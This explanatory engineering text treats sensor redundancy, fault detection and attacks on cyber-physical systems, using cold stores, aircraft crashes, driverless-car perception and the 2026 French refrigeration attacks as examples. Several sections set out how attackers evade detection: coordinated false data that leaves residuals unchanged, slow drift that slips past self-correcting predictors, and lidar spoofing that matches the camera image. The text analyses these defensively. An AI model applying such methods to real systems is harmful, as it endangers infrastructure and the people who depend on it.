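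The result can also depend on how much of the world the model includes. In a model of the cold store's software alone, a false picture can't affect the vaccine's temperature, because only the thermometer controls the cooler. If the model also includes the staff, who close the door when the alarm sounds, a false picture can keep the alarm from sounding, which leaves the door open and lets the vaccine get warm.

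Some assumptions prove false only when the system operates. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone meant to fly 200 millimetres from the walls of an apartment, following them. Its designers had assumed that its forward sensor would detect walls in time, that its position estimate would be accurate enough, and that it would steer around every obstacle it detected. The drone repeatedly hit the wall, although no fault was found in the software.

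The flight records showed that the drone's position estimate was wrong. At one point the drone estimated that it was 210 millimetres from the wall when it was 190 millimetres away. It continued on its course until it crashed into the wall.

Di Placido and colleagues propose that the controller allow for uncertainty in its position estimate and keep a greater distance when the error increases. A fixed allowance of 20 millimetres would match the recorded example but would not have prevented the crash. If the drone still estimated a distance of 200 millimetres when it hit the wall, the error had grown to almost 200 millimetres, less the drone's own size. The controller would therefore need to detect in flight that the estimate was getting worse. Di Placido and colleagues do not report any flights with the revised controller.

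## How many sensors can be wrong at once

Engineers usually protect against a false reading by installing more than one sensor, which they call *redundancy*. The design of a cold store with three thermometers can then rely on an assumption about all three, for instance that no more than one is wrong at a time, instead of assuming that a particular one is right. This is still a sensor assumption, and it belongs in E with the others. It is weaker than trusting one thermometer completely, but the software can't check it directly, just as it can't check the error of a single thermometer.

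### Voting and the median

If two sensors disagree, the software can detect that something is wrong but not which reading to use. The repaired 737 MAX software therefore switches MCAS off when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. A third sensor can break the tie. In general, outvoting f wrong sensors takes f + 1 faithful ones, or 2f + 1 in total. Detecting a large error takes only one faithful sensor, so f + 1 in total are enough.

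For yes-or-no sensors, such as three switches on a door, the software can take the majority answer. For temperatures, it can take the median, which is the middle reading. If at most f of 2f + 1 readings are wrong, the median lies between the lowest and highest faithful readings. The median could be above every faithful reading only if it and the f readings above it were all wrong, but that would be f + 1 wrong readings, more than the assumed limit. The same reasoning rules out a median below every faithful reading.

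An average gives no such protection. For readings of 5.0, 5.3 and 8.5 °C, the median is 5.3 °C and the average is 6.3 °C. If the third thermometer reads 50 °C instead, the median stays the same but the average rises to 20.1 °C. The median also works when no two readings are exactly equal, unlike the voting rule in the brake model of Xiang and colleagues.

### Marzullo's intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) also uses each sensor's stated error. A thermometer that reads 5.0 °C with an error of at most 0.5 °C gives the interval from 4.5 to 5.5 °C, which contains the true temperature unless the thermometer is wrong. If at most f of n thermometers are wrong, the true temperature lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The software therefore reports the range from the lowest to the highest temperature that lies in at least n − f intervals.

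Three thermometers in the cold store give intervals of 4.5–5.5, 4.8–5.8 and 8.0–9.0 °C. If at most one is wrong, the true temperature must lie in at least two of these intervals, so it is between 4.8 and 5.5 °C. This range is narrower than any of the three intervals because it includes only the temperatures that the first two share.

Now suppose that the vaccine is really at 8.5 °C. Moisture has got into a connector that the first two thermometers share, and both read more than 3 °C too low. The intervals and the result are the same as before. The software discards the only correct thermometer and reports a temperature that is wrong by at least 3 °C, with a smaller stated error than that of any single thermometer.

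Allowing for two wrong sensors would avoid this mistake, but the true temperature could then lie in any one of the intervals. The result would be 4.5–9.0 °C, which doesn't tell the software whether the vaccine is too warm. The method can reveal that the assumption of at most one wrong sensor is false, but only when the wrong sensors disagree with each other. If the intervals were 4.5–5.5, 6.2–7.2 and 8.0–9.0 °C, no temperature would lie in two of them, so at least two sensors would have to be wrong.

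A single wrong sensor can also make the result less precise. If the faithful intervals are 4.5–5.5 and 5.4–6.4 °C and the wrong one is 4.0–7.0 °C, the result is 4.5–6.4 °C, nearly twice as wide as either faithful interval. Marzullo proved that the result is never wider than the widest faithful interval if fewer than a third of the sensors are wrong. With one wrong sensor, this guarantee requires at least four sensors in total.

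### Recovering the state of a system under attack

Voting needs several sensors for the same quantity. A car may instead have sensors for position and speed, which are different quantities but related, because speed determines how position changes. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. Their basic model is

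x(t + 1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the *state*, a list of the quantities that describe the system, and A describes how they change from one moment to the next. The readings are y, and C describes how each reading depends on the state. The attacker can add any false values e(t), but only to the same q sensors throughout.

When at most q sensors are under attack, the software can recover the state exactly if every pair of different starting states would produce different faithful readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can change the readings from half of those sensors to match the other state. The software then can't tell which state the car is in, because the readings fit either one, depending on which half of the sensors is under attack.

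Suppose a car moves at constant speed and has three position sensors and two speed sensors. If the car had started 10 metres further along, only the position sensors would give different readings. Since 3 is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, the car can tolerate one false sensor but not two. An attacker can therefore deceive it by shifting two position readings by 10 metres. The other three sensors are still correct, but two of them measure speed and fit either position. If all five sensors measured position, the car could tolerate two false ones.

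No method can guarantee recovery from arbitrary attacks on half or more of the sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2016) expressed the condition for recovering the state when q sensors are attacked in a form that is easier to check: the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed.

These results depend on the model being correct. The basic theorem also assumes no noise, though Pajic and colleagues (2014) showed that limited noise and small model errors lead to a limited error in the estimated state. The calculation can be slow because the software may have to consider every possible set of false sensors, and there are 15,504 such sets when five of 20 sensors are false. The designer also has to supply q, which depends on what an attacker can reach and can't be derived mathematically.

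### False data that agrees with itself

Power companies estimate the state of an electricity grid from hundreds or thousands of meters. Their software looks for faulty meters by calculating *residuals*, the differences between the meter readings and the values predicted from the estimated state. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how an attacker can change the estimate without changing any residual.

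In their model, the readings are z = Hx plus noise, where H describes how each reading depends on the state x. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and the residuals are z − Hx̂. The attacker picks any change c and adds a = Hc to the readings. These are exactly the changes that faithful meters would show if the state had changed by c, so the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residuals are

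(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The terms in c cancel, so the residuals are the same as before, however large c is.

For thermometers in one room, every reading depends on the same temperature, and H is a column of ones. Choosing c = 3 means adding 3 °C to every thermometer:

| | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 | Estimate (average) | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful readings | 4.9 °C | 5.0 °C | 5.1 °C | 5.0 °C | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
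| With 3 °C added | 7.9 °C | 8.0 °C | 8.1 °C | 8.0 °C | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |

A controller that holds the estimate at 5 °C will cool the vaccine to about 2 °C, where even a slight drop takes it below the limit.

The attacker has to know H and control every meter whose reading must change. For the room, that means all three thermometers, but in a larger system it can be a small share of the sensors. If a building has two thermometers in one room and eight in another, changing the first room's two falsifies its temperature. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, control of any m − n + 1 meters always makes such an attack possible, which means any 41 meters in a grid with 100 meters and 60 unknowns.

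The same pattern can arise without an attacker. If a laboratory calibrates all three thermometers against a reference that is 3 °C off, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

A *common-cause failure* is a single event that makes several sensors wrong at once. Even if such events cause only a small share of faults, they can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. The table assumes that each thermometer has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong on a given day. It shows the chance that most of them are wrong, first if their faults are independent, and then if a tenth of each thermometer's faults come from an event that affects them all. Reliability engineers call the second calculation the beta-factor model.

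| Number of thermometers | Majority wrong, all faults independent | Majority wrong, a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |

If faults are independent, going from three thermometers to five makes a wrong majority about 30 times less likely. If the thermometers can also share a fault, adding the two thermometers barely helps, because the shared event alone has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The designer would do better to spend the money on finding and removing the shared cause.

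### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them. According to Albright, whose case study reproduces much of the official report, the water froze during the cruise and both sensors stopped within two minutes, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8. Their readings were close because the aircraft was flying steadily, so both sensors were measuring nearly the same angle when they stuck, and the monitoring software gave no warning.

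The crew wanted to demonstrate the protections that keep an A320 from flying too slowly. They improvised the test at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000. They let the speed fall and waited for the protections to act, but the frozen sensors had disabled them. *Hands across the sea*, by the French investigators David and Sartorius (2011), explains that the stall warning did sound near the correct angle, which indicates that the third sensor was still working. The pilots then lost control while trying to recover.

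The failed assumption was that water would not disable two sensors in the same way at the same time. An analysis could have listed this assumption, because the cleaning instructions already required covers, so somebody had recognised that water was a danger, and one rinse can reach sensors on both sides of an aircraft. David and Sartorius note that manufacturers could test whether a sensor was watertight while it was mounted differently than on the aircraft. They don't think this contributed to the accident, but they call it a safety loophole.

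Similar failures followed. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, reported that all three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 had become blocked during a climb, so having a third sensor did not help. It suspected that the conical plates fitted to the sensors had caused the blockage.

In 2014, two sensors on an Airbus A321 stuck at about 4.5 degrees. *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, from Aviation Safety Network, explains that this was above the 4.2-degree limit for the aircraft's speed, so the software lowered the nose. The third sensor was right, but the software discarded its reading because the other two agreed, as Marzullo's method would have done. The crew had to keep pulling back on the control stick to stay level. According to BFU, the German accident investigation agency, they solved the problem by switching off one of the air-data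 units. This broke up the false majority. The aircraft changed to a simpler control mode, and the crew landed safely.

### AeroPerú 603: one false pressure for every altimeter

AeroPerú Flight 603, the Boeing 757 that took off with tape over its static ports in 1996, had three altimeters, including a standby, and all three stuck just after take-off. The static ports supply outside air pressure to the altimeters, the airspeed indicators and the computers that process air data, as Lopez explains, so these separate instruments shared one source of information.

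The pilots realised that they couldn't trust their altimeters and asked the air traffic controller for their altitude. They thought this was an independent check, but the controller's screen showed a figure that the aircraft's transponder had sent, based on the same false pressure as the altimeter readings. Less than a minute before the aircraft hit the water, the controller confirmed an altitude of 9,700 feet.

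Some sensors that did not use the static ports were still working. The radio altimeters measured the aircraft's height from radio waves reflected off the sea, and the ground-proximity system warned repeatedly that it was too low. The official findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, criticise the captain for not checking the radio altimeters. But an overspeed alarm and a stall warning were also sounding together, and the crew had no easy way to tell which of the many contradictory warnings were real.

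The failed assumptions here were that the three altimeters would not all receive the same false pressure, and that the altitude on the controller's screen was independent of them. An analysis could easily have listed both. The cause was part of a routine job, since workers normally tape over the ports before polishing the fuselage. Tracing each altitude back to its source would have shown that the controller's screen depended on the same ports.

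After the accident, the NTSB (1996) urged regulators to require standard, highly visible covers with warning flags. But flags can fail too. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *787's covered fan cowl static ports* describes a Boeing 787 whose port covers had a warning tail about a metre long. Staff had taped the tail down, as Boeing recommended, so that the wind wouldn't tear it off, and this probably made it harder to see.

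### Gazpromavia 9608: parts on the wrong sides

On 12 July 2024, a Sukhoi Superjet of the Russian airline Gazpromavia crashed about six minutes after leaving a maintenance plant, killing the three crew members. Workers had mixed up the plates that surround the left and right angle-of-attack sensors. Both main air-data systems reported angles that were too high, and the software combined them into one value that activated the stall protection, which pushed the nose down. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024* gives the official findings in English.

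The false angles were only part of the cause. The confused crew also exceeded the speed limit, which activated a separate protection that extended the air brakes and reduced lift while the other protection was holding the nose down. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*, investigators identified the simultaneous operation of both protections as the cause of the accident.

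The aircraft had displayed warnings that its air-data sources gave different speeds, and these had appeared and cleared about 20 times. The pilots compared their two main displays, which relied on systems with the same installation error, found similar speeds of 180 and 190 knots, and continued.

A different kind of measurement, the aircraft's pitch angle, would have revealed the problem. In steady level flight, the air meets an aircraft roughly horizontally, so the angle of attack should about equal the pitch angle. The nose was 5 to 6 degrees up, but the sensors reported angles of attack between 10 and 13.5 degrees, which were at least 4 degrees too high.

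An incident two months earlier shows why the number of wrong sensors matters. FlightGlobal reports that another Gazpromavia Superjet also showed false angles after maintenance, and that its crew switched the captain's instruments to the back-up air-data computer and landed safely. According to AeroInside, one sensor on that flight had jumped to 7.2 degrees while the other two still read about zero. Because only one of the three sensors was wrong, comparing their readings correctly identified the faulty one.

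The failed assumption was that a mistake in fitting one sensor would not be repeated on the other. Again, an analysis could have listed this assumption, since the maintenance manual required workers to return each plate to its original place. Two days after the crash, the manufacturer told airlines to avoid having one mechanic replace more than one of these sensors on the same aircraft. The crew's emergency procedures did not cover this situation, and the manufacturer added guidance for it during the investigation, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024).

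All three aircraft had just come out of maintenance, during which the same people worked on several sensors. These accidents were chosen because their sensors failed together, so they can't show how common such failures are. But in each case, people already knew about the cause and had a procedure to prevent it. The designers of the redundant systems needed to ask what would happen if someone made the same mistake on every sensor.

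### Finding what the sensors share

A designer can look for common causes by asking what the sensors have in common. For three thermometers in the cold store, the answers might include these:

| What they share | How they could all go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The laboratory's reference is 3 °C off | Use a different laboratory for one thermometer |
| Power supply | Interference on the supply shifts every reading | Run one thermometer on a battery |
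| Position | They all hang by the cooling outlet | Spread them around the store |
| Technician | The same mistake occurs three times | Have someone else install one |
| Model | They are all sensitive to the same radio frequency | Buy one of another type |
| Software | One wrong conversion affects every reading | Give one thermometer its own display and alarm |

The power supply is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the measurement. Xiao and colleagues point out that interference travelling along a cable can reach every redundant sensor, and they consider redundancy ineffective against it. They also rate redundancy as high as their scale goes for cost, inconvenience and maintenance, so adding sensors that share a power supply may be expensive and achieve little.

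Placing sensors apart can make their readings harder to compare. If the boxes by the door are normally 3 °C warmer than those by the outlet, thermometers in the two places will disagree even when both are accurate. The software then has to account for the normal difference, or tolerate a disagreement so large that it misses smaller faults.

### Different kinds of sensor

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Xiao and colleagues give the example that different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so one sound is unlikely to disturb them all. In the cold store, mist can blind the camera but doesn't affect a switch on the door. A thief who fools the camera with a photograph of the closed door would also have to find the switch and hold it down.

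The aircraft in the accidents had useful evidence from different kinds of measurement, but nobody acted on it. On the XL Airways flight, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The estimates differed because two angle-of-attack sensors were frozen. The aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. Even if they had, they might not have understood its importance, because it didn't mention the angle of attack.

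A simple majority vote can discard this kind of evidence. On the AeroPerú flight, three altimeters that shared a false pressure would have outvoted one correct radio altimeter. It would be better to give each independent source one vote, however many instruments it feeds. The software also has to allow for sensors that measure different things. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so over mountains its reading should differ from that of an altimeter that shows height above sea level.

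Many systems take a weighted average of their sensors' readings instead of voting, and give more weight to the sensors that seem more precise. If the errors are independent, the standard weight is 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of a sensor's error. Suppose a car estimates its position from lidar, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and GPS, with a typical error of 1 metre. GPS then gets about 1% of the weight, and a false GPS reading that is 10 metres off moves the estimate by only about 0.1 metres. If the car enters an area with few landmarks and the lidar's typical error grows to 3 metres, GPS gets 90% of the weight, and the same false reading moves the estimate by 9 metres.

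Xiao and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues that uses this effect on a car's positioning system, which combines GPS, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion sensors both become uncertain, GPS dominates the result, and an attacker can control the car's estimated position with false GPS signals alone.

### Attacks on combined cameras and lidar

Driverless cars often combine cameras with lidar to detect objects, which makes some attacks harder. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2022) found that earlier attacks, which used false lidar signals to make an object appear in empty space, did not work when the software also checked the camera picture.

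They then designed an attack that was consistent with the camera image. It places the false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The image shows a car in that direction but doesn't give its distance accurately, so it seems to confirm the false points. The camera was an independent check on whether a car was there, but not on the distance, which the attacker had changed. All eight detection programs they tested were vulnerable, including those that combined both sensors.

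An attacker can also affect both the camera and the lidar with one physical object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a computer to design objects whose shape changes both the picture and the lidar points so that software misses them. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across the objects and programs they tested, and they made a 3D-printed version to try with real sensors. The sensors worked properly and recorded the object, but the software that interpreted their data had weaknesses that a single shape could exploit.

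Sometimes one wrong sensor is enough to make a system that combines several sensors fail. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng et al., 2024) tested six programs that combined camera and lidar data by attacking only the camera, using specially designed printed patterns, and found all six vulnerable. In one result, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.824 to 0.353, although the lidar data were unchanged. A neural network that has learned to rely on the camera can make mistakes even when the lidar shows the object clearly.

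Most of these experiments used research software, recorded data or simulations, so the success rates may not apply to cars on the road. Any designer can still run a test based on them by falsifying one sensor at a time and measuring how much the combined result changes. If falsifying the camera alone can make the system miss a pedestrian, the system does not tolerate one wrong sensor, however many it has.

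## Checking readings in operation, and what to do when a check fails

Separating sensors from one another makes false readings rarer, but some will still occur, so the software has to check for them while the system runs. The designer has to decide what the system should do when it finds one. A list of deviations, such as the guide-word table for the cold store, is a good place to start because each row describes what a false reading would look like.

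### Turning a list of deviations into checks

The table gives a simple check for each of five deviations, assuming one reading a minute.

| Deviation | Check | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| A broken wire sends the reading to an extreme | Reject anything outside −10 to 40 °C | Any false value inside the range |
| A loose plug makes the reading jump | Reject a change of more than 1.5 °C in a minute | An error that grows slowly |
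| A full buffer delivers old readings | Reject a timestamp more than five minutes old | Old readings with new timestamps |
| The reading sticks | Raise an alarm if it hasn't changed in two hours | A stuck value with electrical noise on top |
| One of two thermometers is biased | Raise an alarm if they differ by more than 1 °C | An error that both share |

Each limit needs a reason. Two thermometers that each read within 0.5 °C of the true temperature can differ by at most 1 °C, so a larger difference means that at least one is wrong. The limit of 1.5 °C a minute comes from the probe's thermal lag. When someone opens the door and the air jumps by 10 °C, a probe with a time constant of ten minutes starts to rise by 1 °C a minute, and the software shouldn't reject those readings. The 5 °C jump at Charles de Gaulle airport took 12 minutes and would have passed this check, but a comparison with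 neighbouring stations would have caught it.

A rate check that compares each reading with the previous one flags a sudden, lasting error only once. If the reading drops by 4 °C and stays there, the first false reading fails, but the next one is the same and passes. The software can instead compare each reading with the last one it accepted, allowing for how far the temperature could have moved since then. If the temperature can change by at most 0.02 °C a minute, the false reading passes after 4/0.02 = 200 minutes. The alarm therefore has to stay on until somebody has looked at the thermometer.

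### Residuals and the choice of a threshold

A more sensitive check predicts each reading and watches the residual. If r(t) is the reading and p(t) the prediction, the residual is

e(t) = r(t) − p(t), with an alarm if |e(t)| > h

where h is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The prediction can concern any quantity that the fault would change. If the cold store's thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the log shows a normal 5 °C, but the vaccine is at 9 °C and less heat leaks in from the room. If the leak is proportional to the temperature difference and the room is at 20 °C, the cooler has to remove only 11/15 of the usual heat, so it runs about 27% less. Software that predicts the cooler's running time could detect this. It would also need the room's temperature, because a room at 16 °C with the vaccine at a correct 5 °C produces the same running time. The check therefore relies on a second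 thermometer and on the new sensor assumption that this thermometer reads correctly.

A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Suppose the random errors in a temperature residual are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and independent from minute to minute. The last column applies to a fault that makes the reading 0.6 °C too high for ten minutes.

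| Threshold h | False alarms | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 °C | 3.9 a day | 0.1% |
| 0.8 °C | One every 11 days | 18% |
| 1.0 °C | One every 3.3 years | 79% |

Averaging residuals improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed errors, but it delays detection. The mean of 16 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, so a threshold of 0.25 °C on each block of 16 gives one false alarm in about 53 years. A lasting error of 0.6 °C will almost certainly trigger an alarm within about half an hour. But a false reading that lasts a single minute has to be 4 °C off to move the average by 0.25 °C, so a designer might test both individual readings and averages.

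These rates are optimistic because the model leaves out events, such as a delivery of warm boxes, that would probably cause most false alarms in practice. A higher threshold does little to prevent those alarms.

### Why slow drift passes

No model of a cold store stays accurate for months, so many predictors correct themselves with the sensor they are supposed to check:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + m(t) + K·e(t)

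Here m(t) is the change that the model expects, and K, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each residual goes into the correction. If the sensor drifts by k with every reading, the residual grows until the correction K·e keeps pace with the drift. It then stays at

e = k/K.

With K = 0.1, a drift of 0.1 °C a week, or 0.00001 °C a minute, produces a residual of 0.0001 °C. That is far below every threshold in the table, so the thermometer can keep drifting until the vaccine spoils without this check detecting it.

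An attacker can do the same thing faster by adding 0.01 °C every minute. The residual stays at about 0.1 °C, but after 6 hours and 40 minutes the reading is 4 °C off. With a threshold of 0.8 °C, the chance of an alarm in that time is about 9%. A sudden error of 4 °C sets off the alarm at once, but the predictor closes a tenth of the remaining gap every minute, so after 16 minutes the residual is back under 0.8 °C even though the reading is still 4 °C off. The lens-cover detector of Ma and colleagues had the same weakness when it added suspicious frames to its reference. The same remedy works here, so the software should stop correcting the predictor as soon as an alarm begins.

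A smaller K would expose the attacker, since at K = 0.001 the same manipulation would push the residual towards 10 °C. But a smaller K also enlarges the residual caused by errors in the model. If the model is wrong by 0.001 °C a minute, K = 0.001 gives a permanent residual of 1 °C and constant false alarms. The weekly drift would still produce a residual of only 0.01 °C, so detecting it requires an outside reference, such as the monthly comparison with another thermometer. An attacker who controls every reading that goes into the prediction can leave the residuals unchanged, as Liu, Ning and Reiter proved for power grids.

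### Rejecting inputs that surprise a world model

A neural network called a *world model* can learn to predict roughly what the next picture from a car's camera will contain, even though nobody can write a formula for that picture. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used a world model named DreamerV3 to control simulated cars and robots and to reject faulty inputs.

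At each step the model holds a summary h of the past, from which it forms an expectation p about the current situation z. It then takes in the sensor data x and forms a revised estimate q. The *surprise* is the distance between the two:

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the data confirm the expectation exactly. For two bell curves of the same width σ with centres a distance e apart, it equals e²/(2σ²), so in this case a threshold on surprise is equivalent to a threshold on the residual.

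The software looks for the set of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. Six sensors form 63 possible sets, and each added sensor roughly doubles that number, so Zollicoffer and colleagues devised a faster search that performed about as well as trying every set. They also switched off random sensors during training, because a missing sensor also raises surprise if the model was trained only with every sensor present.

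The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA on three tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Across 72 settings, up to five sensors were made to fail through faults such as glare, blocked views, jitter and delay, and the software was not told which had failed. Each data point covers 15,000 simulated steps. The method's scores stayed high as more sensors failed. Under one kind of random noise, it matched a model trained on that noise, although it had not been trained on it. In a second simulator, Safety Gymnasium, it was more robust than the alternatives across a range of faults.

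At least one sensor always worked in these experiments, so the results also rest on the assumption that the sensors don't all fail at once. The rule favours data that match what the model predicted, which matters for safety because a frozen picture of an empty road may produce less surprise than a true picture of a child running into it. Glare and jitter are poor tests of this problem because they look unlike any normal scene. A designer should also test plausible false pictures and rare but real events, and count how often the software rejects the wrong sensor.

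A car whose only sensor is a single camera can't switch to another when the picture is badly corrupted. Zollicoffer and colleagues let the software reject such a picture and act on the world model's prediction instead. This can work for a short time, but the car has no usable camera image during it, and the prediction won't include a pedestrian who appears in the meantime.

### Testing a sensor by challenge and response

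All the checks so far detect a fault only when it happens to show in the readings. In a *challenge*, the system makes a known change and checks that the reading responds correctly. The cold store's controller could run the cooler for ten minutes at a random time and check that the measured temperature falls as expected. A stuck or replayed reading would fail this test. A thermometer that reads 4 °C too low would pass, because its reading would still fall by the expected amount.

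A lamp in the camera's view could flash a new random pattern for each check. If each of ten intervals is randomly light or dark, an old recording has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. Someone who can see the lamp and edit the video quickly enough could still pass the check.

Nuclear arms inspectors face a harder version of this problem because the country they are inspecting may have both a reason and an opportunity to tamper with their radiation detectors. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, adapted a method from software testing. In fuzz testing, programmers feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it misbehaves, and in differential testing they compare the responses of systems that should behave alike. Vavrek and colleagues applied the idea to physical inputs, so that one test covers a detector's hardware and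 software together. They tried it on a sodium iodide spectrometer, which measures the energies of gamma rays, and detected two types of tampering.

Two types are enough to show that the idea can work, but not to show how many others it would catch. A hidden circuit like those in *SenTrojan* would be hard to catch, because it can respond normally to every challenge except the one signal that triggers it.

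### Sensors that report their own uncertainty

A much older idea, from the early 1990s, puts some of the checking inside the sensor. By then many industrial sensors contained a microprocessor, which could measure quantities the controller doesn't receive, such as the supply voltage or current leaking past the sensing element. A *self-validating sensor* uses these measurements to send an uncertainty and a status with each reading. After a fault it keeps reporting, corrects the reading if it can, and widens the uncertainty to match.

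The cold store's thermometer might normally send "5.0 ± 0.3 °C, clear". If it detected moisture in its wiring, it could correct for the leak and send "5.0 ± 1.2 °C, blurred". If its wire broke, it could send the last good value with the status "blind" and an uncertainty that grows as fast as the vaccine's temperature could change.

This gives the controller a simple rule: carry on as long as the whole interval lies between 2 and 8 °C. With the door shut, the vaccine moves by at most 0.02 °C a minute, so after a break at 5.0 ± 0.3 °C the interval reaches the limits after

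(3 − 0.3)/0.02 = 135 minutes.

The staff then have two and a quarter hours to fix the thermometer, whereas with a plain thermometer the controller would have had to act at once. But the controller has to keep the temperature near its target without new readings, and the bound no longer holds if someone opens the door.

The sensor can account only for faults that its own diagnostics cover. It can't detect, for example, that it hangs beside the cooling outlet. Someone who tampers with the sensor could also make it send a false temperature with a very small uncertainty. This would do more damage than a false temperature alone if the controller gives more weight to precise readings.

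### Choosing a response

Barak Or, founder of the company STATE16, reviews safeguards for robots and vehicles in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026). The review lists four alternatives to carrying out a planned action: the system can modify the action, block it, switch to a fallback or pass the decision to a person. It defines a *silent failure* as a case where the system goes ahead with an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or that the evidence is too weak to justify. A robot that drives through a gap it couldn't see properly has therefore failed even if the gap was clear.

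The review includes an example of a warehouse robot. At speed v, with a reaction time τ, braking deceleration a and safety margin d, the robot needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a) + d

to stop. At 1.2 m/s, with τ = 0.25 s, a = 1.6 m/s² and d = 0.2 m, this is 0.95 metres. If something blocks the sensor's view so that the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, it shouldn't go ahead as planned. It doesn't have to stop either, since the same formula gives a stopping distance of just under 0.8 metres at 1.04 m/s. A small reduction in speed is enough.

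Every response can do harm in the wrong circumstances, and someone can provoke it deliberately.

| Response | How it can do harm | How someone could provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | The software discards the only correct reading, as on the Airbus A321 in 2014 | Falsify two thermometers in the same way so that they outvote the third |
| Estimate without it | The estimate gets worse with every minute | Cut the thermometer's cable, then prop the door open |
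| Slow down | Another car hits a slow one from behind | Shine a bright light into the camera |
| Stop | The cooler stays off and the vaccine warms | Transmit radio interference near the cable |
| Call a person | Nobody answers, or the staff assume it is another false alarm | Set off the alarm every night for a week, then break in |

Attackers can often provoke a response more easily than they can deceive the system, because they only need a reading that fails a check, not a believable one. Combining a strict check with a drastic response may therefore give attackers a way to turn the system off. A useful test for each response is whether the system could tolerate it every day for a month.

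Which response works also depends on how much time is available. A person needs minutes or hours to reach a cold store, which is fine if the vaccine stays within its limits for 135 minutes. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over, so alerting the driver works only if the car also slows down.

### The attack on French supermarket refrigeration

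A rise in temperature is normal while a freezer defrosts. Ice builds up on the cooling coil, so from time to time the controller stops the cooling and warms the coil to melt it. This also warms the air in the freezer. To avoid an alarm at every defrost, controllers commonly suppress the high-temperature alarm until the cycle is over.

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. They changed the defrost settings to high temperatures, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the official report from France's national cybersecurity agency. Shops lost large amounts of stock, and fires started in at least 15 cases. McLaughlin and Rosman, in *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), valued the spoiled food at millions of dollars. France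 blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for these attacks but not for later ones in other European countries, according to ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *French Supermarket Hack* (2026) cites a report that the attackers extended some defrost cycles to eight hours to delay alarms. The official account mentions neither longer cycles nor delayed alarms, and the agency's first alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), doesn't describe what the attackers changed. The claim is plausible, because a defrost that ends at a set temperature lasts longer if somebody raises that temperature, but it rests on press reports.

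The attackers changed controller settings, and nobody has shown that they falsified any sensor readings. The thermometers may have reported the rising temperatures correctly all night. Better thermometers, or a majority vote among three, would not have helped if the controller treated the warming as part of a defrost.

*French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) relays a *Le Monde* report that attackers changed freezer settings at a shop near Bordeaux from −22 °C to 150 °C, and that a technician saw several settings change every second. A range check on the settings might have helped by rejecting 150 °C for a freezer, and a rate check by rejecting changes faster than anyone can type. Both checks would have to run somewhere the attackers couldn't reach, because anyone who controls the controller can also switch off its checks.

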